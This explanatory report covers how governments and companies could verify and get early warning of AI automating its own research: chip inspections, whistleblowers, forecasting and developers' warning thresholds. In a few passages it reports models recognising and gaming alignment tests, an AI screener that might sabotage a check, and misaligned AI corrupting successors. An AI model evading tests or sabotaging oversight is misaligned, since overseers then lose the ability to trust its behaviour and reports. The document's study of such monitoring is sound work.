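Suppose the transcript has 10,000 equal stretches and the inspectors re-run 100 of them, which takes 1% of the original compute. If 3% of the stretches are false, the inspectors have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of them. If only ten stretches are false, the chance is about 10%.

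Inspectors also need to detect forged parts of a training transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test for this, and nobody has yet proved that any version is secure. Shavit's proposal needs a test that holds up even against a government willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a developer can't be sure which ones a forged transcript has to pass.

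Inspectors have to examine far more chips to catch a small run than a large one. Shavit calculates how many are needed for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, they would have to examine 24,300 a year. The same formula gives 7.6 million inspections a year for an experiment of 10^21 FLOP, which means inspecting each chip about every five days.

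Proof of training is promising for large runs but hopeless for small experiments. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of individual chips. A device would hash and time-stamp everything going in or out, and the developer would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the traffic. The proposal doesn't include a way to find undeclared data centres.

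### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Inspectors inside a data centre can compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration, read activity logs and look for tampering. On-site inspection has many precedents. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections each per year, and the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Software is harder to inspect because a developer can alter or move code much faster than hardware.

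A right to inspect is also worth little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal research of any size. Interviewers look for accounts that contradict each other. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could start quickly, because it needs no new technology. But insiders can be wrong, afraid or loyal to the project, and many see only a small part of it.

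Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each insider independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 94% with 287 insiders. If AI took over most of the work and only 20 insiders remained, the chance would fall to 18%.

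Whistleblowing would thus become less reliable as AI development got closer to recursive self-improvement. People would still build and maintain the data centres, but they might not know what the AI agents running there were researching. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI agents that do engineering work to report violations themselves. A dishonest developer could remove that training, though the people who did so could blow the whistle.

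National intelligence agencies can look for undeclared projects without anyone's permission, by recruiting sources or intercepting communications. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they know something, which makes it hard to convince other governments. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), unilateral methods like these can show in broad terms what another country is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but give no reliable detail about its computations.

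### Research inside a declared data centre

A company could approach recursive self-improvement without hiding any chips. Suppose it has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips, which serve customers and run the company's own AI agents. One agent is writing software for a bank, while another is rewriting the training procedure for the company's next model. Both agents use the same model on the same kind of chip, and their power use looks much the same. To tell the agents apart, an inspector would have to know what each was writing.

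Measurement error can also hide small experiments. If inspectors can account for the site's compute only to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. In 100 days, those chips could run about 17,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds for agents, take even less compute.

Workload classification is the attempt to work out what kind of job a chip is doing. The more precise an answer inspectors want, the more of a company's information they have to examine.

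| What inspectors examine | What they could distinguish | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Training from the use of finished models, roughly | Little |
| Data passing between chips | A declared job from a different large job | Model weights and training data |
| Code and experiment logs | Routine engineering from research into new training methods | Trade secrets |
| Text that agents read and write | Research on a successor from work for customers | Customers' data and unpublished ideas |

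Baker and colleagues conclude that high-level measurements such as power draw are too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of AI development. A monitor looking for research automation would probably need to see code, logs and text.

Scher suggests that an AI system, instead of a person, could screen a developer's code and research documents and report only signs of forbidden research. Outsiders would have to be sure that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it. They would also have to trust the system itself, which might be unreliable or even try to sabotage the check.

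Confidential computing is another way to protect secrets. Two parties agree on a program, a chip runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic. The hardware is the weak point, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading chip companies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

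Checking how much of its research a company has automated is easier than proving that it ran no secret experiments. Suppose a company declares that 26% of its compute goes to autonomous research when the true figure is 35%. An examiner who picks 400 chip-hours at random from the logs and classifies each one correctly will usually get within five percentage points of the true share. That is close enough to expose the false figure without finding every small experiment. The method works only if the logs are complete and the company and the examiner agree on what counts as autonomous.

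Secret research may also show up later, in the models. To use a new training method in a frontier model, a developer has to include it in the code for a large training run, where inspectors could see it. Scher also suggests testing models for gains in ability that the developer's declared research doesn't explain. These checks detect a discovery only once somebody uses it, so they give less warning than monitoring the research itself. They also require access to a company's unreleased models.

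### How ready the designs are

Several research groups have combined these methods into larger designs.

| Design | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Ten methods, from satellite images to reporting by the chips themselves | Whistleblowing, customs data, financial records and satellite images are closest to ready; tracking and reporting by chips need the most research |
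| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Six largely independent layers | Layers that rely on people need little preparation; technical layers will probably remain possible to get around until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Special hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides trust | Not possible at the time; possible after five years of serious effort |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Chip tracking, monitored data centres and limits on research | Technically sufficient if adopted immediately, in the authors' view, but without political support |

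Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that the system can still work if one fails. Three rely on equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. All six are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so even a complete system might not detect small experiments.

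Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms may improve rapidly, so their conclusion that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing within five years is encouraging. They are less sure about detecting an AI emergency from data-centre activity, which they rate "maybe" possible after the same five years.

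Five years may be too long. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, and the serious effort would end in 2030 even if it had begun when the study came out. Inspectors, interviews and whistleblower schemes could be ready sooner, but companies and governments would have to accept much more intrusion.

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the four. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Yet 16 H100s could run about 200 experiments of 10^21 FLOP a year without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance frontier AI, and relies mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce that ban. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of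 thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes the ban easier to enforce, but less so if AI systems can do the research too.

The authors focus their rules on training, but they acknowledge that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. That would require more invasive checks. A treaty that monitored only training would not cover the growing share of research that AI already does.

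Political agreement is at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, was still exploring what the two countries could verify together.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many of these ideas come from nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, much as the same chips can run a chatbot or design a better AI. IAEA inspectors compare nuclear material with a country's declarations and use cameras and numbered seals to detect tampering. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's tools could apply to AI. AI chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are physical objects that are hard to make and come from a small number of facilities.

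But the compute needed for a given AI capability may shrink quickly, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. If it falls by two-thirds every year, a model that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train would take only about 120 of the same chips 100 days in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of verification proposals and finds that most of their measures are slight variations on the same approaches. The proposals don't assess whether those measures will still work as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

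Model weights and research ideas are harder to track than uranium, which has to be stored somewhere and can't be used again once a country has used it. Weights can be copied any number of times, and a research idea can be sent in an email. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build one, but to check whether an agent has found a better way to train models, they may have to read the discovery itself.

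Nuclear tests are also much easier to detect from far away than AI experiments, because they shake the ground and can release particles into the air. An AI experiment may leave no trace outside the building. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on remote methods such as satellites and radar. An AI treaty that relied on remote methods alone could cover little more than the construction of large data centres.

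When remote methods aren't enough, governments can end up settling for a narrower agreement, as they did with nuclear testing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but they disagreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year to check for secret underground tests. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept only three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and both went on testing underground. Governments that can't agree on access to AI companies may similarly end up monitoring large training runs but not the research inside declared data centres.

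## Combining signals and the limits of warning in advance

A government could have test scores, company records, outside assessments and satellite images and still not know whether recursive self-improvement was one year away or ten. Some researchers doubt that any combination of such evidence could settle the question beforehand.

### Evidence that fits both theories

At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, the participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field. The other expected slower progress that would level off with people still ahead in some important areas. Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence could hardly settle the disagreement in advance, because each group's assumptions make contrary evidence look temporary. For example, as AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks, the fast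 group expects each automated task to speed up work on the rest. The slow group can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to define and assess, so rapid progress through them only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner.

Measurements of research speed also can't reveal a bottleneck before it starts to limit that speed. Suppose AI can never do one kind of task, which makes up 5% of research. By Amdahl's law, research can then never go more than 20 times faster. But if very fast AI does half of the work, research goes about twice as fast whether or not that limit exists, and if it does nine-tenths, about ten times as fast. The limit changes the measured speed only after AI has taken over the other 95% of the work.

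Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, illustrates it with two planets. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault was in Newton's theory. Le Verrier's approach was reasonable both times, and he couldn't have known in advance when it would work. Astronomers could wait decades for the answer, but Jang worries that decisive evidence about AI may come too late for governments to prepare.

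### No agreed alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about artificial general intelligence. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. The alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

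Yudkowsky expects the signs of advanced AI to remain open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that chess needed less general intelligence than many had thought. AI's first impressive achievements will tend to be in tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Experts can miss the signs too. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

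Famous misjudgements like Wright's don't show how often experts who said "fifty years" were right. The situation in 2026 also differs from Wright's case, because people inside the companies say automated research is near. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's November findings surprised so many people, since insiders had been openly giving the same warning. Outsiders had some reason to discount that warning, because Anthropic's figures were unaudited, as Tom's Hardware noted.

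Yudkowsky's argument is more about agreement than knowledge. People obey fire alarms partly because they have practised doing so. Governments could likewise agree in advance to treat a certain reading of an indicator as an alarm, even if it were only moderate evidence that recursive self-improvement was near.

### Faster progress with several possible causes

Because evidence about the hardest research tasks may arrive late, a monitor also has to watch for faster progress, which can have several causes.

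Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed none. Within a few months, developers had used more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

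Claude Mythos Preview's high scores in April 2026 were just as ambiguous. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a slow period.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, which would keep paying off.
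- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd favoured a fluke or a large training run but couldn't rule out the other explanations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may have optimised more heavily for its internal benchmarks. The scores fitted all of these explanations, but only researchers working faster would mean that the feedback loop had begun.

### Readings that changed minds

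A government needs to know whether the odds have changed enough to justify acting, which doesn't require proof that one theory is right. Later measurements can narrow down the theories. By November, about half a year after Todd wrote, METR had seen Anthropic's records and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This counts against one of the two explanations Todd had favoured, although readers have to trust METR's judgement. Yudkowsky himself wrote that confident predictions are rarely possible beyond a year or two, which leaves some room for predictions over shorter periods.

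Several forecasters also changed their views in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected slightly slower progress than in 2025 but came to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains one of his errors. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. Even so, according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

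Greenblatt had also said what evidence would radically shorten his forecasts. Redwood Research describes it as evidence that AI was helping Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything from coding to meetings. He thought this very unlikely at the time, but naming the evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away later.

The largest revision came from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The term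 means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

When a model gave a reading such a low probability, there is reason to doubt both the reading and the model. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a pace of 1.3 times, which would leave the forecasters much less to explain. The forecasters' revised model gives a median date of February 2027 if the 1.7 figure is correct, and a later date if AI's boost in May 2026 was 1.2 times.

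These revisions show that evidence can lead careful forecasters to change their views. But the people who revised already took very fast progress seriously, so their revisions don't establish that evidence can end the dispute between the two groups at the workshop.

### Forecasts of acceleration and what followed

Forecasts with numbers and dates can be compared with what happens. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). They asked eight experienced AI forecasters and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests) how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple.

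The study measured progress as growth in effective compute, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The event would happen if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

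| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Success at month-long projects would have brought the experts' and superforecasters' views close together. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed little, because many participants already expected one by 2027. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The study is suggestive at best, because it had only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

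The three-fold question is still open. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast covers one company for one year and uses a different scale. It also uses a later baseline, starting in March 2024. The pilot's baseline ends at the start of 2024, before an acceleration of about 90% that Epoch AI found on its own index. Multiplying the two speedups gives about 3.6 times the earlier pace for Anthropic, or 2.7 times with METR's figure for all developers. The comparison is rough because index points aren't effective compute, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look low.

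The acceleration also came before the expected sign, AI winning at month-long projects, so a monitor that waited for that sign would have missed the doubling in pace. In November 2026 the best time horizon was about a work week, and models had failed to design useful evaluations.

If the question resolves "yes", the result will favour the experts by 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1. If it resolves "no", the result will favour the superforecasters by only 92 to 80, or 1.15 to 1. Working out which group forecasts AI better would therefore take many such questions.

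Other forecasts from early 2026 also look too slow so far. A simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, published in METR's *Notes* in February, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months.

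### Combining two alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that fully automated AI research is less than a year away. It has a sensor, such as a test or a company statistic, that gives an alarm in 70% of cases where this is true and 20% of cases where it is false.

Out of 1,000 such situations, automation would be close in 100, and the sensor would give an alarm in 70 of them. It would also give an alarm in 180 of the other 900. After an alarm, the chance that automation is close is therefore 70 out of 250, or 28%. In general,

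odds after = odds before × P(reading if close) / P(reading if not close)

An alarm multiplies the odds by 70/20, or 3.5, and silence multiplies them by 30/80, or 0.375. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the government can multiply the odds again in the same way.

| Readings | Chance that automation is close |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One alarm | 28% |
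| Two independent alarms | 58% |
| One alarm and one independent silent sensor | 13% |
| Two independent silent sensors | 1.5% |
| Two alarms based on the same company data | 28% |

If both sensors reflect the same company data, the second alarm adds nothing. If the second sensor is independent half the time and copies the first otherwise, two alarms give 36%, which is much closer to the result for one alarm than for two independent alarms.

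The formula also makes the workshop's dispute more precise, because a reading that is equally likely under both theories multiplies the odds by 1 and so isn't evidence for either.

### Which sources are independent

Many of the real sources share data, people or methods.

| Evidence | Where the data come from | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI-led share, code figures and staff polls | Anthropic's staff and records | All pass through one company |
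| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's scores, records and interviews | Anthropic's own figures |
| AI Futures Project's revised forecasts | Mostly METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures | Anthropic and METR |
| OpenAI's task success and pretraining loss | OpenAI's records | METR's analysis of the loss |
| METR's time horizons | METR's tests of public models | METR's other work; access from companies |
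| Epoch AI's index | Benchmark scores | The method behind Anthropic's index |
| Public discoveries and chip rental prices | Public records and markets | Little |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because an error in Anthropic's data could shift several of the forecasts together. One method extends Anthropic's automation figures, another extends its staff's estimates of their own productivity, and a third keeps only simulations that match METR's reading.

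The forecasters also talk to each other. Cotra, who called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, thanked Greenblatt and two members of the AI Futures Project for their help with her post. In the spring, Todd estimated that AI was making progress about 1.2 times faster than it would have been otherwise. That estimate used Greenblatt's figure for staff productivity, and the AI Futures team had told Todd that theirs was similar. Both figures now look low. These exchanges probably improve each forecaster's reasoning, but they also make agreement among the forecasters weaker evidence that they are right.

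Shared funding seems less of a problem than shared access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, partners with the UK AI Security Institute, and advises the European AI Office. An official who hears the same warning from METR and a government institute should check whether the institute has its own data. Data points on a single chart may not be independent either. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart had the same dates as public ones, and suspects that each pair came from one pre-trained model.

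Public discoveries are a more independent signal. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but found no dramatic change in the discovery of better-optimised algorithms. The mathematics finding is already out of date, because AI systems proved several famous conjectures that autumn. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the company behind it, but companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose.

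Independence alone doesn't make a source useful. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that preprints contained no more results than before and that errors in mathematical theorems hadn't declined. This is good evidence about open science, but a company could automate its research without affecting academic papers. Suppose a sensor based on such papers gives an alarm in 10% of cases where a company has automated its research and 5% of cases where it hasn't. If there is no alarm, a 10% probability of automation falls only to 9.5%.

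Market data are also hard to interpret. Todd noted that the price of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months after falling for years, which could mean that AI work had become more valuable or that coding tools had caused a temporary rush for chips. Revenue can mislead too, because total revenue growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. If one company has annual revenue of $9 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

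### False alarms and missed ones

How strong the evidence should be depends on what the government would do about it. If a needless response costs C, and a timely one prevents a loss of L, the government should act when the chance that automation is close exceeds

C / (C + L)

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is about 5%, so the government in the example should act on its 10% starting estimate without waiting for an alarm. If the loss is only twice the cost, the threshold is 33%. One alarm raises the estimate to only 28%, so the government should act only after a second, independent alarm raises it to 58%. An official who mistook two alarms from the same company for independent ones would act believing the chance was 58% when it was 28%.

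Asking a company for its records costs little, so it can be sensible at a low probability. Halting a training run costs far more.

The government can also choose how to combine its sensors.

| Rule | True cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 70% | 20% |
| Act if either of two gives an alarm | 91% | 36% |
| Act only if both give an alarm | 49% | 4% |

The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated readings. If the government reads one sensor every quarter, and each quarter's errors are independent, it has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when automation isn't close. Requiring both sensors to agree lowers that to 15%, but any one reading then misses about half of the true cases. Officials who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

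The harm from a missed warning depends on how quickly automated research affects the outside world. Toner and colleagues describe two possibilities. AI that can do AI research may quickly master other fields, or it may need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each one. In the second case, governments would have some time to respond even if they had missed the warning.

### How old a reading is when it arrives

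An assessment can be months out of date when it is published. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but published this judgement on 5 November, 113 days later. If the best time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, it would have doubled during that delay.

If time horizons double every d months, then after a delay of t months they have grown by a factor of 2^(t/d).

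| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

At the 2019 to 2025 pace of one doubling every seven months, a six-month-old report was out of date by a factor of 1.8. At the recent pace, a three-month-old report is equally out of date. If the pace doubled again, a six-week-old report would be too. A reporting schedule that works today could therefore become too slow.

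A monitor can correct for a known delay by extending the trend to the present, but this assumes that the trend hasn't changed since the last reading. Shortening the delay is safer. Brinsa points out that the date when most Anthropic employees get access to a model is especially useful. A company could report that date the same day without revealing how the model works.

### When a metric starts to matter

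People often change their behaviour when something depends on a number, which makes the number a worse measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no direct reason to pad the count. If bonuses or legal duties depended on it, the figure would be even less informative. A rule that applied once AI led half a company's research would similarly encourage the company to rate borderline tasks as human-led.

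Companies may also share less under strict disclosure laws. Some workshop participants with government experience valued the information that AI companies were willing to give agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that such laws could give company lawyers more say over what staff share, and could set requirements that soon go out of date. This is a reason to keep informal sharing alongside mandatory reporting, but not a decisive argument against mandatory reporting, since a company can stop sharing informally whenever it likes.

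Models can also change their behavior when they are tested. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake.

Suppose that, in the invented example, gaming cuts the sensor's alarm rate in true cases from 70% to 35%, while the false alarm rate stays at 20%. An alarm then raises a 10% chance to only 16%. If there is no alarm, the 10% chance falls to 8% instead of 4%, so a government that didn't know about the gaming would underestimate the risk.

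Forecasts can also change behaviour. If companies or governments slow down because of a warning, the predicted date may pass uneventfully and the forecast will look wrong. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which would help later readers tell a bad forecast from a warning that people heeded.

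## Warning thresholds and who acts on them

A warning threshold is a reading, set in advance, at which a developer or government must take a stated action. Deciding on the action beforehand makes it more likely that someone will take it. Frontier developers have written thresholds for self-improvement into their own safety policies, and current laws mostly leave the thresholds to them.

### From a reading to an action

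To set a threshold, somebody has to choose a quantity, such as the pace of progress, and judge what level of it would be dangerous. The alarm should go off at a lower level, because safeguards take time to build and readings arrive late. If the reading doubles every d months, and a developer needs L months between the alarm and the danger, then

warning level = danger level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose that progress at three times its old pace would be dangerous, and that the pace is doubling every year. A company that needs six months to tighten its security should set its alarm at 2.1 times the old pace. If readings are also 113 days old when they arrive, as METR's judgement on Anthropic's July models was, it should set the alarm at 1.7 times.

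Someone also has to decide whether the reading has reached the warning level and how sure they need to be. The required action should be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the company took it.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

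- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

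Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of its usual progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, had one threshold for AI that could do all of an entry-level researcher's work and another for dramatic acceleration (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that this was getting harder to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new threshold included compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress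 into one, which could have meant doubling either the growth in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also cover both faster progress and full automation.

| Company and version | Faster progress | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost |
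| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

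A company could test a model for full automation before handing it the work, but the result would be hard to trust because good tests for research ideas and strategy are lacking. Faster progress is easier to recognise, but usually only afterwards. OpenAI gave a new model generation every four weeks as an example of its "Critical" pace. If that pace had to last three months before it counted, about three new generations would already have arrived. Anthropic reduces this problem by counting an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one.

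OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security at "High", the rating the company first gave for self-improvement in November 2026. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### An alarm set below the danger level

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposed a danger level with separate warning signs below it. The danger level is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. If the compute needed for a given capability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four months, falling to an eighth in a year.

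Davidson wants companies to pause at either of two warning signs, unless they already have strong protective measures. The simpler sign is that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of software progress. The other is that AI can do many research tasks by itself. This second sign guards against a sudden jump from an ordinary pace to a threefold one. A test for it only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would be very likely to pass, and doesn't have to predict the speed-up. For example, a company might set ten research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them won't accelerate progress much.

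The pace of progress counts as doubled when three years' worth arrives within 18 months, so that a lucky spell doesn't trigger the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough. The choice of window greatly affects how much notice a company gets. The table assumes the pace starts at its old level and then rises steadily.

| Pace doubles every | Warning sign | Pace when the alarm goes off | Time until the danger level |
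|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years' progress in 18 months | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 2 years | 1 year's progress in 6 months | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| 1 year | 3 years' progress in 18 months | 3.2 times | Already passed, by about 5 weeks |
| 1 year | 1 year's progress in 6 months | 2.4 times | 4 months |

The longer window fails when acceleration is fast because its average includes the slow months at the start. Measuring every two months, as Davidson suggests, could delay the alarm by up to two more months. The shorter window gives much better notice, but a fluke can trigger it more easily.

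Anthropic's threshold is close to Davidson's danger level. In Anthropic's example, overall progress can double without extra compute only if software improves three times as fast. At Davidson's warning sign, software improves twice as fast, which would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put its speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026. The two schemes use different baselines, but a company following Davidson's might well have had to pause that autumn.

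To continue, the company would need, among other measures, security that can keep out both a well-resourced state and the company's own best models, and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside organisation would also have to sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

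Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the current wording of the threshold took effect. Anthropic estimated the acceleration due to AI at less than a factor of two, but METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

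Much of the dispute was about rounding. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator, which is the equivalent of 11 days short of two years' progress in one year. No measure of AI capability is that precise. METR's main estimate in October had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.33. If the July figure of 1.97 had the same standard error and was as likely to be too low as too high, there was about a 46% chance that the true speed-up was at least two.

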